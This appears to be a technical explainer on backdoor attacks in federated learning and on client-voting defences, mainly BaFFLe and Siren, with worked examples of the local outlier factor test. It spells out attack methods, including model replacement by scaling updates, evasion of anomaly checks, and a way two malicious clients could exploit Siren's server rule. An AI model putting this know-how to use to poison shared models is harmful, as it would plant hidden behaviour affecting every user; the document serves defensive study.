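# Client voting on new global models to detect backdoors in federated learning

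## Federated learning, backdoors and the idea of asking clients to check

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, might be a phone or a hospital. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A central server averages those changes into a shared global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, while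 hospitals have trained models on medical records and banks on payment fraud.

This privacy weakens security because the server never sees the training data. A client can train on doctored examples, or simply send in doctored weights, to plant hidden behaviour in a model that everyone then uses. In one family of defences, the other clients test each new global model on their private data and vote on whether to keep it.

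### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often thousands of them. Suppose that N clients have enrolled. At the start of a round the server picks n of them at random and sends each one the current global model, G. Client i trains G for a few passes over its private dataset and ends up with a local model, L_i. It sends the server the difference L_i − G, which is its local update. The server then computes the new global model, G', as

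G' = G + (λ/N) Σ (L_i − G)

The sum runs over the n chosen clients, and the arithmetic applies to each weight separately. The global learning rate, λ, sets how far a single round moves the model. If λ = N/n, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/n and G' is exactly the average of the n local models. With 100 clients and 10 per round, this requires λ = 10. Setting λ = 1 instead would move the global model only a tenth of the way towards that average.

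McMahan and colleagues originally gave more weight to clients with larger datasets. Researchers who study backdoors usually weight all clients equally, because a malicious client could gain influence by claiming to have an enormous dataset, as Rieger, Krauß and colleagues explain in *CrowdGuard* (2022).

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is planted behaviour that makes a model give an attacker-chosen label to certain inputs while it acts normally on others. Backdoor accuracy, often called "attack success rate", is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy, often called "clean accuracy", is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants high backdoor accuracy without changing main-task accuracy. Only the attacker can measure backdoor accuracy, since nobody else knows which inputs to try.

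There are three common kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. In one, the attacker stamps a small patch of pixels onto some training pictures and relabels them, for instance as "bird", so that the finished model classifies any picture with that patch as a bird. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker must also add the patch to the picture being classified. Several malicious clients can split the patch, each training on one piece. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, compared split and whole patches with the same number of attackers and found that most of the advantage researchers had long attributed to splitting came from having more attackers.

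The second kind, usually called a semantic backdoor, relies on a natural feature. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to label cars as birds when the cars were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. Nobody needs to edit the picture, so an innocent user's photograph can set off the backdoor. The same researchers also made a word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor is triggered can choose a feature that does not otherwise occur, such as an unusual hat. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes eyeglasses and scarves as triggers that still work when the viewpoint changes, but most of that evidence comes from ordinary centralised training, and it found little on how well they work in federated learning with defences in place.

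In the third kind, the attacker relabels a whole class so that the model assigns every picture in it to another class. This is the least subtle of the three, because any client with correctly labelled examples of that class has inputs that the model now gets wrong. By contrast, a client may well have no picture of a car against a striped wall. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, contains only twelve that Bagdasaryan and colleagues could use.

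### How one client can replace the model

Averaging protects the global model against a careless attacker. In the setting above, with N = 100, n = 10 and λ = 10, an attacker might train a backdoored model, X, in which one weight is 0.56 instead of the global model's 0.50. If the attacker sends the unscaled difference of 0.06, the server divides it by ten and the weight moves to only 0.506. The other nine clients' updates also change the weight, and later rounds soon erase what remains of the attacker's contribution.

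So the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and sends 0.60. After the division the weight lands on 0.56, as intended. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this move model replacement. In general the attacker submits

G + (N/λ)(X − G)

in place of an honest local model, and the factor N/λ cancels the λ/N in the server's formula. The trick also needs the honest updates to sum to roughly zero. They come close to doing so once the model has nearly finished learning, which is why the attack works best late in training. The factor depends on the settings: in the researchers' own CIFAR-10 experiments λ was 1, so the attacker had to scale by 100. An attacker who does not know N and λ can raise the factor from round to round and watch the backdoor accuracy.

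A single malicious client, chosen for a single round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% and left main-task accuracy unchanged. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. An attacker who only poisoned the training data, without scaling the update, did not plant a backdoor in one round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as controlling 20% with data poisoning alone. The near-100% figure is limited evidence because Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each image backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three pictures. That narrow test is still enough for an attacker who needs the model to misclassify only a few particular scenes.

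An update a hundred times too large is easy to spot. To evade servers that check for abnormal updates, the same researchers devised "constrain-and-scale" training, which minimises the sum of the attacker's training error and a penalty for looking abnormal.

### Secure aggregation and the bind it creates

In many systems the server cannot inspect individual local updates, because these can reveal the data they were trained on. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) illustrated this risk with a phone keyboard in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. A typical word-prediction model has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that weight only if the user typed the word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore tell which words the user typed from which of these weights changed.

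The remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 3 and 9. The first adds 40 and the second subtracts it, the second adds 25 and the third subtracts it, and the third adds 12 and the first subtracts it.

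- The first client sends 5 + 40 − 12 = 33.
- The second sends 3 − 40 + 25 = −12.
- The third sends 9 − 25 + 12 = −4.

The server adds these up and gets 17, the correct total, because each secret is added once and subtracted once. The real protocol wraps the numbers around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random.

Phones sometimes drop out, though, and when one does, its secrets no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its secrets into encrypted shares and distributes them among the other clients, so that enough of those remaining can reconstruct the secrets of one that drops out. But the server could falsely claim that a client had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask the client's update when it arrived. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues added a second mask to every update. The remaining clients will help remove only one of the two masks on any update.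 The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients and, with about a thousand clients and a million weights, less than doubles the traffic.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used secure aggregation with thousands of clients per round to train keyboard and text-selection models. Google's newer keyboard system instead relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. The guarantee the paper describes for secure aggregation holds against an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

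All this helps the attacker. The server cannot detect that one update is a hundred times larger than the rest, and if it later finds a backdoor, it cannot tell who sent it. It also cannot replace the average with a median, which would ignore extreme values, because a median requires the individual numbers. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) describes the conflict between concealing the updates to protect the data and analysing them, which seems necessary to catch the attacker.

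The server cannot inspect the client updates that go into the average, but it could test the resulting global model if it had suitable data. Usually it has none, because federated learning is designed to keep clients' data away from the server. Some defences give the server a public dataset, but this does not allow a proper test because public data is often unlike clients' data. McMahan and colleagues had already pointed out that people do not write text messages in the style of Wikipedia, and that the photographs on their phones are unlikely to resemble those on Flickr.

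### Skewed data

Data also differ from client to client. One person photographs dogs and another boats, and a children's hospital sees different illnesses from a hospice. Researchers call such data non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"), or skewed. Skewed data is normal in federated learning, and it makes honest clients hard to tell from dishonest ones because honest updates already point in many directions.

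To study skew, researchers divide an ordinary dataset unevenly among clients. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. A single parameter, α, controls how uneven the shares are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to give each of 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. With a very large α, every client has the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client ends up with pictures of only one class. Skew alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In their most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1%, and changing the server's update rule raised this to 76.9%.

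Values of α from different papers need some care, because there are two conventions. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full value and describes 0.5 as severe skew. With ten classes, that 0.5 corresponds to 5 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues. Much of the work on backdoors uses CIFAR-10 with a value of 0.9, following Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Under the second convention, a client with 500 pictures would then hold 50 per class on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. Two such clients might look like this (the counts are invented, but typical of such a draw):

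| Class | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 88 |
| Car | 143 | 3 |
| Bird | 31 | 120 |
| Cat | 78 | 19 |
| Deer | 4 | 61 |
| Dog | 66 | 9 |
| Frog | 25 | 134 |
| Horse | 97 | 14 |
| Ship | 38 | 7 |
| Truck | 6 | 45 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

If a new global model has begun to mistake some cars for birds, client A has 143 chances to notice. Client B has three.

### Asking the clients

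Still, the clients together hold the data that the server lacks, and earlier work has already had them test models. In a Google scheme from *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019), phones test a model on local data kept out of training and report only the scores, to measure the model's quality. Assumpcao and Villas use the same kind of report for defence. Clients report the new global model's loss, a measure of its error, on their own data, and the server goes back to the last approved model if the average loss has risen by more than a set proportion, 25% in their experiments. They tested this with twelve clients against attackers who sent random noise or reversed their updates. Such attacks ruin the model for everybody, but a backdoor is designed to leave ordinary performance unchanged, so checking for a jump in average loss is probably the wrong way to detect one.

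In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a random group of clients tests the new global model in each round. They compare it with its recent predecessors, class by class, on their private data, and the server discards the model if enough of them object. The clients need only the global models, so secure aggregation can stay in place. The attacker also has to get a backdoor past test data that he has never seen.

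## The case for letting clients accept or reject each global model: BaFFLe

Only the attacker knows which inputs trigger a backdoor. Andreina and colleagues regard this asymmetry as the main difficulty in defending against backdoors, because an attacker can choose one that the defender's test happens to miss. They argue for client voting because federated learning also gives the defender an advantage. Honest clients hold data that the attacker has never seen, and the server can ask them to test the model on it.

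An attacker makes a backdoor look harmless by training the model on poisoned examples, which teach it the planted behaviour, mixed with correctly labelled ones, which preserve its ordinary performance. The attacker can then test the model on clean pictures and retrain it until no class shows unusual errors. If the attacker's data closely resembles the tester's, even a class-by-class check may then miss the backdoor.

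A network that learns to label cars in front of striped walls as birds probably also changes its labels for some other pictures, perhaps cars beside a fence. The attacker can correct these side effects only if they show up in the attacker's own pictures. Ten clients with different pictures, in different proportions, have a good chance of finding some of the remaining errors. The clients do not need a picture that contains the trigger, and Andreina and colleagues designed their experiments so that no validating client had one. When they simulated an attacker who made such corrections, the clients still caught most of the attempts.

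Skewed data makes honest updates hard to tell from malicious ones, but it also helps the defense by making the clients' test sets hard for an attacker to predict. The server also draws new validating clients at random in every round, so the attacker cannot prepare for particular clients.

BaFFLe also allows secure aggregation to stay in place, because the clients judge only the global model. For the same reason, attackers gain nothing by spreading a backdoor over several clients. Spreading makes each update look more ordinary, which helps against a server that inspects updates one by one, but BaFFLe's clients test the averaged model.

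Voting cannot keep a poisoned update out of the average or reveal who sent it. Andreina and colleagues accept a "milder security objective", which is to detect a successful injection so that the honest participants can react. They designed their local test for semantic backdoors and only conjecture that other tests could detect other kinds. The voting protocol would not have to change for those tests, because it works with any test that gives a yes-or-no result.

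### Origins in a master's thesis

The scheme grew out of an internship at NEC Laboratories Europe in Heidelberg in 2019. In the resulting master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, Möllering looked for a defence that would work alongside secure aggregation and found none in the literature.

She began with a server that has its own test set. After each round, the server counts the new model's mistakes in each class and compares the pattern with that of recent rounds. She then added the clients because a real server may have little or no test data. In her "feedback loop", the server sends the new model to the clients, who run the comparison themselves. She also tried clustering the activations inside the network, hoping that backdoored pictures would form a separate cluster. She dropped this idea because thresholds that caught 80% of the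 poisoned cases also flagged 80% of the clean ones.

In the thesis, each of ten clients received the new global model and the ten before it. For every pair of successive models, the client reduced the changes in its class-by-class error rates to a single number. It objected if the newest number was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the past ones. Three objections were enough to discard the model. The best version detected about 80% of the poisoned updates and raised false alarms on about 8% of the clean ones.

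Möllering did not implement secure aggregation, but she explained how it would work with her defence. A client that objects to the model sends no update, and the aggregation protocol treats that client as having dropped out. She left several questions open, including the right number of objections, other datasets, and attackers who know about the defence. Two of her supervisors, Ghassan Karame and Giorgia Azzurra Marson, took these up with her and Sebastien Andreina in BaFFLe, short for "Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning".

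BaFFLe's main technical change was to keep every class separate in the local test. The best version in the thesis added up the changes over all classes, so a rise in one class could cancel a fall in another.

### The feedback loop

Andreina and colleagues add the following steps to an ordinary training round, r:

1. The server combines the clients' updates, through secure aggregation if it wishes, and obtains a new global model, Gʳ.
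2. It picks n validating clients at random.
3. It sends each of them Gʳ together with a history of the ℓ + 1 most recently accepted models. The number ℓ is the look-back window.
4. Each validating client tests Gʳ on its private data and returns a verdict of 0 ("clean") or 1 ("poisoned").
5. The server counts the 1s. If there are at least q of them, where q is the quorum, it discards Gʳ and starts the next round from the previous model, Gʳ⁻¹. Otherwise it accepts Gʳ, which joins the history.

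The server has to send the history because a client may not already have it. With 100 clients and ten places per round, a client takes part once every ten rounds on average, but the gap can be much longer. These repeated downloads are the protocol's main overhead.

If the server waited for every verdict, a client that never answers would hold up step 5. Andreina and colleagues suggest accepting the model unless q clients object, so a missing answer counts as approval.

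The voters may include the attacker's own clients, which can approve a backdoored model or reject clean ones until training stalls. A low quorum q lets a few malicious clients block training, while a high one can let a backdoor through if a few honest clients have unsuitable data. Andreina and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients chosen in a round are malicious, and they used q = 5 out of ten by default.

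As described so far, each round needs an extra exchange of messages, since the server must collect the verdicts before it can send out a model for training. To avoid this, Andreina and colleagues have the same clients do both the testing and the training, as Möllering had done. A client chosen in round r first tests the model from round r − 1. If the model passes, the client trains it and returns its verdict with its local update. If not, the client sends only its objection. Clients therefore check each model one round late, at the start of the round that would build on it.

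### What each client measures

Suppose that a client has a labelled dataset D and wants to test a model f. For each class y it computes two per-class error rates:

- The source-focused error is the share of D that belongs to class y and that f assigns to some other class.
- The target-focused error is the share of D that belongs to other classes and that f wrongly assigns to y.

Each misclassified image counts twice, once toward the source-focused error of its true class and once toward the target-focused error of the class the model predicted. If a backdoor makes the model classify certain cars as birds, and the model also misclassifies some ordinary cars as birds, the source-focused error for "car" and the target-focused error for "bird" both rise.

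In both cases the client divides by the size of its whole dataset, so a class with few pictures has little influence. If a client has three cars among 500 pictures and the model gets all three wrong, the source-focused error for "car" rises by 0.6 percentage points. The thesis divided by the size of the class instead, so the same three mistakes would raise the error from 0 to 100%.

High error rates prove little by themselves, because a client may simply own difficult pictures. So the client looks at how they change from one model to the next. For an old model f and a new model f′, it calculates for each class

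vˢ(y) = source-focused error of f − source-focused error of f′

vᵗ(y) = target-focused error of f − target-focused error of f′

A positive value means that the new model makes fewer mistakes of that sort. If |Y| is the number of classes, there are 2|Y| such values, or 20 for CIFAR-10. Together they form a vector, **v**, or a point in a space with 2|Y| dimensions. The distance between two such points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

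From the history of ℓ + 1 models, the client computes ℓ of these points, one for each step from an accepted model to the next. It computes one more for the step from the last accepted model to the one under test. Honest training improves a mature model gradually, so the old points should lie close together. The client then decides whether the new point belongs with them.

### The local outlier factor

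*LOF*, a 2000 paper by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, showed why flagging every point that lies more than a fixed distance from the rest can fail. Its example has a loose cloud of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a single stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray point can be nearer to the tight cluster than the points in the loose cloud are to one another. In that case, any distance that flags the stray point also flags much of the loose cloud.

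The local outlier factor compares how densely points are packed around a given point with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. This suits federated learning, where one client's error rates may vary a lot from round to round while another's hardly change. A fixed distance threshold would be too strict for the first client or too lenient for the second.

The calculation has one setting, the number of neighbours k, and proceeds in four steps.

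1. For each point o, find its k-distance, which is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For a point p and a neighbour o, take the larger of two numbers, the actual distance between them and the k-distance of o. This is the reachability distance from p to o. It puts a floor under small distances, so that random differences between close neighbours do not matter.
3. Average the reachability distances from p to its k nearest neighbours and take the inverse, 1 divided by that average. The result is the local reachability density of p. It is high where points are crowded.
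4. Divide the average density of p's neighbours by the density of p itself. This ratio is the local outlier factor.

A factor near 1 means that the area around p is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours. A factor of 4 means that the neighbours' areas are, on average, four times as dense. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a cluster have factors close to 1. If the largest reachability distance in the cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest, these points have factors between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. For example, if the distances range from 2.0 to 2.5, the factors lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

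The method provides a degree of oddness and no cut-off, so Andreina and colleagues had to supply one. They set k = ⌈ℓ/2⌉, half the look-back window, rounded up. The client scores the new point against the points that precede it. It also scores each of the last ⌊ℓ/4⌋ accepted points (a quarter of the window, rounded down) against the points that preceded that one. The mean of these older scores is the threshold, τ, and the client votes to reject if the new score is higher. With ℓ = 20, k is 10, each point has 14 predecessors to compare with, and the threshold is the mean of five scores. (The published pseudocode numbers the new point ℓ + 1 but compares score number ℓ with the threshold. This looks like a slip, since the accompanying text applies the test to the new point.)

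### From error counts to a vote

The following numbers are invented. A client has 500 pictures of cars, birds and ships. The look-back window is ℓ = 8, so k = 4, each point has five predecessors to compare with, and the threshold is the mean of two scores.

The last accepted model mistakes 18 cars for birds, 16 birds for ships and 13 ships for cars. The model under test makes the same kinds of mistake but takes 25 cars for birds. In numbers of pictures:

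| Class | Source errors, old | Source errors, new | Change | Target errors, old | Target errors, new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18 | 25 | −7 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Bird | 16 | 16 | 0 | 18 | 25 | −7 |
| Ship | 13 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Overall accuracy has fallen only from 90.6% to 89.2%. The example uses counts of pictures instead of error rates because dividing every count by 500 would shrink all distances by the same factor and leave the local outlier factor unchanged. The new point is (−7, 0, 0, 0, −7, 0), with the three source changes first.

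In each of the last seven accepted steps, the number of mistakes changed by one picture:

| Step | Change from one accepted model to the next | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One bird fewer taken for a ship | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | One car more taken for a bird | (−1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) |
| 4 | One ship fewer taken for a car | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 5 | One bird more taken for a ship | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) |
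| 6 | One car fewer taken for a bird | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 7 | One ship more taken for a car | (0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) |
| 8 | One bird fewer taken for a ship | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

The client compares the new point with steps 4 to 8 and does not use step 1. The four nearest neighbours are steps 4, 5, 7 and 8, each at a distance of √(7² + 7² + 1² + 1²) = 10, so the density around the new point is 1/10 = 0.10.

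The neighbours are much closer to one another. For example, step 8's reachability distances are 2 to step 6 and 2.83 to each of steps 4, 5 and 7, which average 2.62. The density around step 8 is therefore 1/2.62 = 0.38, and the other three neighbours have the same density by symmetry. The new point's local outlier factor is 0.38/0.10, or about 3.8.

To set the threshold τ, the client scores steps 7 and 8 against the steps before them. Both score 1, because in this example each step is as far from its nearest neighbours as those neighbours are from their own. So τ = 1. The score of 3.8 is above this threshold, so the client votes to reject the new model.

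The rule is sensitive to small changes. If the new model had mistaken only one more car for a bird, it would have scored exactly 1 and passed. With two more, it would have scored 1.2 and the client would have voted to reject it. Real histories are messier and make the threshold less sensitive, but the rule still has no safety margin, since any score above the recent average counts as suspicious. An honest client will sometimes vote to reject a good model, and the scheme relies on the quorum to keep such votes from deciding the outcome.

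The local outlier factor also ignores whether a change is an improvement or a decline. If the new model had corrected seven of the misclassified cars, it would have scored about 3.6, and the client would have voted to reject an improvement. Sudden improvements are common early in training, so this is a serious problem then, but it is tolerable later, when they are rare.

### How BaFFLe's authors tested it

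Andreina and colleagues ran their experiments on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. FEMNIST contains about 814,000 small pictures of handwritten digits and letters. They trained a ResNet18, a standard neural network for classifying images, on each dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 3,550 |
| Training clients per round | 10 | 10 |
| Validating clients per round | 10 | 10 |
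| Skew (Dirichlet parameter) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Backdoor | Cars in front of a striped wall become birds | One whole class becomes another |
| Server's share of the data | 1%, 5% or 10% | About 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% |

A single malicious client carried out the attack by model replacement. On FEMNIST, Andreina and colleagues had the attacker relabel the class it had the most examples of as another class chosen at random. Relabelling a whole class is much easier to notice than the striped-wall backdoor used on CIFAR-10, and Möllering had already said that an ordinary accuracy check would catch it. Only the CIFAR-10 results therefore test the central argument.

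Andreina and colleagues compared letting only the clients vote, having the server alone run the same local test on its own share of the data, and adding the server's vote to those of the clients. The smallest server share on CIFAR-10, 1%, is about what one client holds, so the server-only arrangement shows roughly how well a single tester does alone. On CIFAR-10, the server alone raised clearly more false alarms than the clients together at the window length they finally chose.

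The main experiment started from a mature model, trained for 10,000 clean rounds to an accuracy above 90%. Another 20 clean rounds filled the look-back window. The attacker attacked in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and the run ended after round 50. Andreina and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. They tried windows of 10, 20 and 30 rounds and chose 20, because the other two each missed attacks in some settings.

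With that window and a quorum of five, BaFFLe detected all the poisoned models on both datasets and rejected fewer than 5% of the clean ones. Andreina and colleagues published this result in the proceedings of the International Conference on Distributed Computing Systems in July 2021. The result covers only attacks known at the time.

The 100% detection rate also comes from only fifteen poisoned models per setting, three in each of five runs. If the attacks are independent, a defence that catches all fifteen could still have a true miss rate as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Results were similar across settings with different server shares, which adds some confidence, but all the CIFAR-10 runs used the same backdoor.

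In the thesis, detection was about 80% and false alarms about 8%. The local outlier factor may explain some of the improvement since then, but neither work isolates its contribution, and several other things changed as well. The thesis used a smaller network that reached about 78% accuracy, a window of ten models and a quorum of three, and its attacker struck every tenth round throughout training. A mature and accurate model changes less from round to round, so a sudden change stands out more whatever the statistical test.

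### The assumption of a clean history

The clients look for changes between a new model and the models already accepted. If the accepted models contain a backdoor, a new model with the same backdoor shows no change, so the clients have no reason to reject it.

A poisoned model that is accepted once also weakens the test for a while. Suppose it scored 3.8, as in the example, but too few other clients objected. Its score now counts towards the threshold. With a window of 20, one score of 3.8 and four of 1 have a mean of 1.56, so a client with these scores would tolerate larger changes until five more accepted models had pushed the high score out. If honest training meanwhile began to remove the backdoor abruptly, the error rates would jump back, and the clients could vote to reject the repaired model because the test ignores the direction of change.

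Möllering started the defence in the third round, arguing that it is hard to guarantee that hundreds of unguarded rounds were clean. She required a trusted environment only for the first few rounds. Andreina and colleagues started late because honest updates change an immature model's error rates so much that the clients would reject many of them and slow the training. They also considered early attacks fairly harmless, because a backdoor soon disappears from a model that is still changing quickly.

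To check this, Andreina and colleagues trained models from scratch for 800 rounds. The attacker submitted poisoned updates in rounds 100 and 300, when there was no defence. The researchers switched the defence on at around round 530, when the model was beginning to settle, and the attacker then submitted poisoned updates about every 15 rounds until round 680. On CIFAR-10, the two early backdoors lost most of their effect within one round. They faded less sharply on FEMNIST, where the model settled more slowly. Once it was on, the defence missed only one attack, which was on FEMNIST.

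The result supports starting the defence late, but it hardly tests what happens when the history itself is poisoned. The last unguarded attack came in round 300, some 230 rounds before the defence began, and the look-back window covers only the latest 20 steps. By then the poisoned models had long since left the window, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoors had also faded. Andreina and colleagues did not test an attack just a few rounds before the defence began, when the model was more mature and a backdoor was likely to last longer. Such an attack would have put a working backdoor into the models that the clients use as their standard.

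## The case for treating client alarms as a prompt for a server check: Siren

BaFFLe's server acts on the total number of votes, so it needs most of the voters in a round to be honest. *Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives clients less power. A client that finds fault with the new global model raises an alarm, which prompts the server to run its own checks. Any client may lie, so the server trusts neither the alarms nor the updates. It uses a small set of clean examples that no client can alter to help it decide.

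Siren's main attraction is that the server does not need an honest majority of clients if it can measure how good each client's model is. Guo and colleagues assume only that the server and at least one client are honest, and they tested Siren with eight malicious clients out of ten. They also wanted to let honest clients protect themselves. A Siren client can refuse a bad model, whereas a client has to train whatever model it receives when only the server defends the system.

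### The client's side

Each client sets aside a small part of its data as a private test set and keeps the local model that it trained in the previous round. When a new global model arrives, the client does the following:

1. It measures the overall accuracy of both models on its test set.
2. If the global model does badly by comparison, the client raises an alarm.
3. It then trains on its remaining data. It starts from the global model if it raised no alarm, and from its own last model if it did.
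4. It sends the server the alarm status, a single 0 or 1, together with its local update.

Siren's client check takes much less traffic than BaFFLe's because the client doesn't download a history of accepted models. But the client's own model is a good basis for comparison only if it is recent. In the main experiments, all ten clients trained in every round. A phone that the server picks once in several hundred rounds would compare the global model with a very old one, and even a damaged global model might perform better.

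The exact alarm rule is a puzzle. Let ω be the accuracy of the global model on client i's test set, and ωᵢ the accuracy of the client's own last model. Guo and colleagues print the condition for staying silent as

ω − ωᵢ ≥ C_c

where C_c is a positive threshold, 4% in their experiments. Taken literally, a client stays silent only if the global model beats its own by at least four percentage points. With a global model at 90% and a local one at 89%, the client would raise an alarm about the better model. A client whose own model scored above 96% would always raise an alarm, since no global model can score more than 100%. Once training had settled, honest clients would probably do so in most rounds. That makes no sense alongside the server's procedure, which treats silence as the normal response of an honest client to a clean model.

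Guo and colleagues probably meant C_c as a tolerance, so that a client raises an alarm only if the global model is clearly worse than its own. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), which describes a later system with almost the same alarm procedure, gives the rule in that form, with clients staying silent if ω ≥ ωᵢ(1 − C_c). If C_c is 4% and the local model's accuracy is 90%, the client raises an alarm when the global model's accuracy is below 86.4%. Guo and colleagues found that large values of C_c badly reduced the final model's accuracy, but this fits both readings, because a large C_c causes constant alarms under the rule printed in *Siren* and missed attacks if C_c is a tolerance.

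### The server's side

The server holds 100 labelled examples, which Guo and colleagues call the root test set. If no client raises an alarm, the server averages all the updates as usual, without testing them. If any client does, the server reconstructs the local model of each client that raised an alarm by adding that client's update to the global model, then measures the model's accuracy on the 100 examples. Its next step depends on whether all of these models score within ten percentage points of the best one.

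| What the server finds | What it concludes | What it builds the next model from |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | The current global model is clean | The current model and all updates |
| Alarming clients score alike, and the best silent client does about as well | The alarms are false | The current model and the updates of the better silent clients |
| Alarming clients score alike, and the best silent client is over ten points worse | The current model is poisoned and the silent clients are malicious | The previous model and the alarming clients' updates |
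| Alarming clients' scores diverge | The current model is poisoned, and both honest and malicious clients raised alarms | The previous model and the updates of the better alarming clients |

Guo and colleagues also count four cases, but they split the first row in two and combine the two middle rows. When no client raises an alarm, there may be no attack, or malicious clients may have sent their first poisoned updates in this round. The server cannot distinguish these two cases, so it lets the first poisoned updates into the next global model and relies on the honest clients to notice them a round later.

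(The formula for going back to the previous model is probably a misprint. Suppose that a weight was 0.50 before the attack and is 0.80 in the poisoned model, and that an honest client's own model has 0.52. The client's update is measured from the poisoned model, so it is −0.28. Guo and colleagues add this to the previous model, which gives 0.22 instead of 0.52.)

The server also compares the directions of the updates. An update is a long list of numbers, u, and the server takes the most accurate client's update, v, as its reference. The angle θ between them follows from

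cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the sum is negative, which means that the two updates push the model in broadly opposite directions, and the server treats u as malicious. With two weights, for instance, v = (3, 1) and u = (−2, 1) give −6 + 1 = −5, so the server would reject u. Without this test, the global model's accuracy sometimes collapsed for a while when 80% of the clients were malicious.

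The server can keep an optional penalty count for each client so that it doesn't have to keep checking the same offenders. Each time it judges a client malicious, it adds one to that client's count. Once the count exceeds 0.45 times the number of clients, the server ignores the client by default. With ten clients, the server does this after judging a client malicious five times. Skewed data can make honest clients look malicious, so the server subtracts 0.5 from a banned client's count each time the client looks honest, and the client can return when its count falls below the limit. Without this reduction, Guo and colleagues needed a limit of about 0.8 times the number of clients for the best accuracy.

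### How the server handles lying clients

Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and have wrecked the global model, which now scores 40%. The six honest clients' own models score about 88%, so these clients raise alarms and continue training from their own models. If the malicious clients stay silent and send bad updates again, the server finds that the silent clients score far worse than those that raised alarms, and drops them. If the malicious clients also raise alarms, scores diverge among the clients that raised them, and the server keeps only the clients that score well.

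The malicious clients could also raise false alarms about a clean model. Siren's server then uses some computing time to check the models, finds that those from clients that raised no alarm are just as good, and ignores the alarms. Under BaFFLe's default quorum of five, four malicious clients would need only one mistaken vote from an honest client to have the clean model discarded.

But two malicious clients can exploit this procedure. Suppose that the global model is clean and the eight honest clients are silent. Both malicious clients raise alarms, but one sends an accurate model with a backdoor and the other sends a useless model. Their scores diverge, so the server concludes that the global model is poisoned. It assumes that any honest client would have raised an alarm, so it ignores all eight silent clients. It then rejects the useless model and builds the next global model from the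 backdoored update alone.

The server could fix this weakness by testing the silent clients' models in that case as well. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule, which is a fragile assumption for a published defence.

### The experiments

Guo and colleagues trained small image classifiers for 40 rounds, mostly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes, but also on CIFAR-10. To skew the data, they sent each picture, with a probability of 0.5, to the group of clients assigned to its class. Two of their three attacks were meant to ruin the model. In sign-flipping, a malicious client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by a negative number, here −4. In label-flipping, it trains on pictures with the wrong labels, so that class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on.

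The Siren paper compares its method with two defences that run only on the server. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the updates for each weight. The figures below are main-task accuracies in per cent, with ten clients.

| Data and share of malicious clients | Attack | No attack | Siren | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
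| Fashion-MNIST, even, 40% | Sign-flipping | 91.46 | 90.94 | 88.18 | 68.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, even, 40% | Label-flipping | 91.46 | 90.64 | 87.81 | 79.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, skewed, 40% | Sign-flipping | 90.53 | 88.88 | 84.66 | Below 80 |
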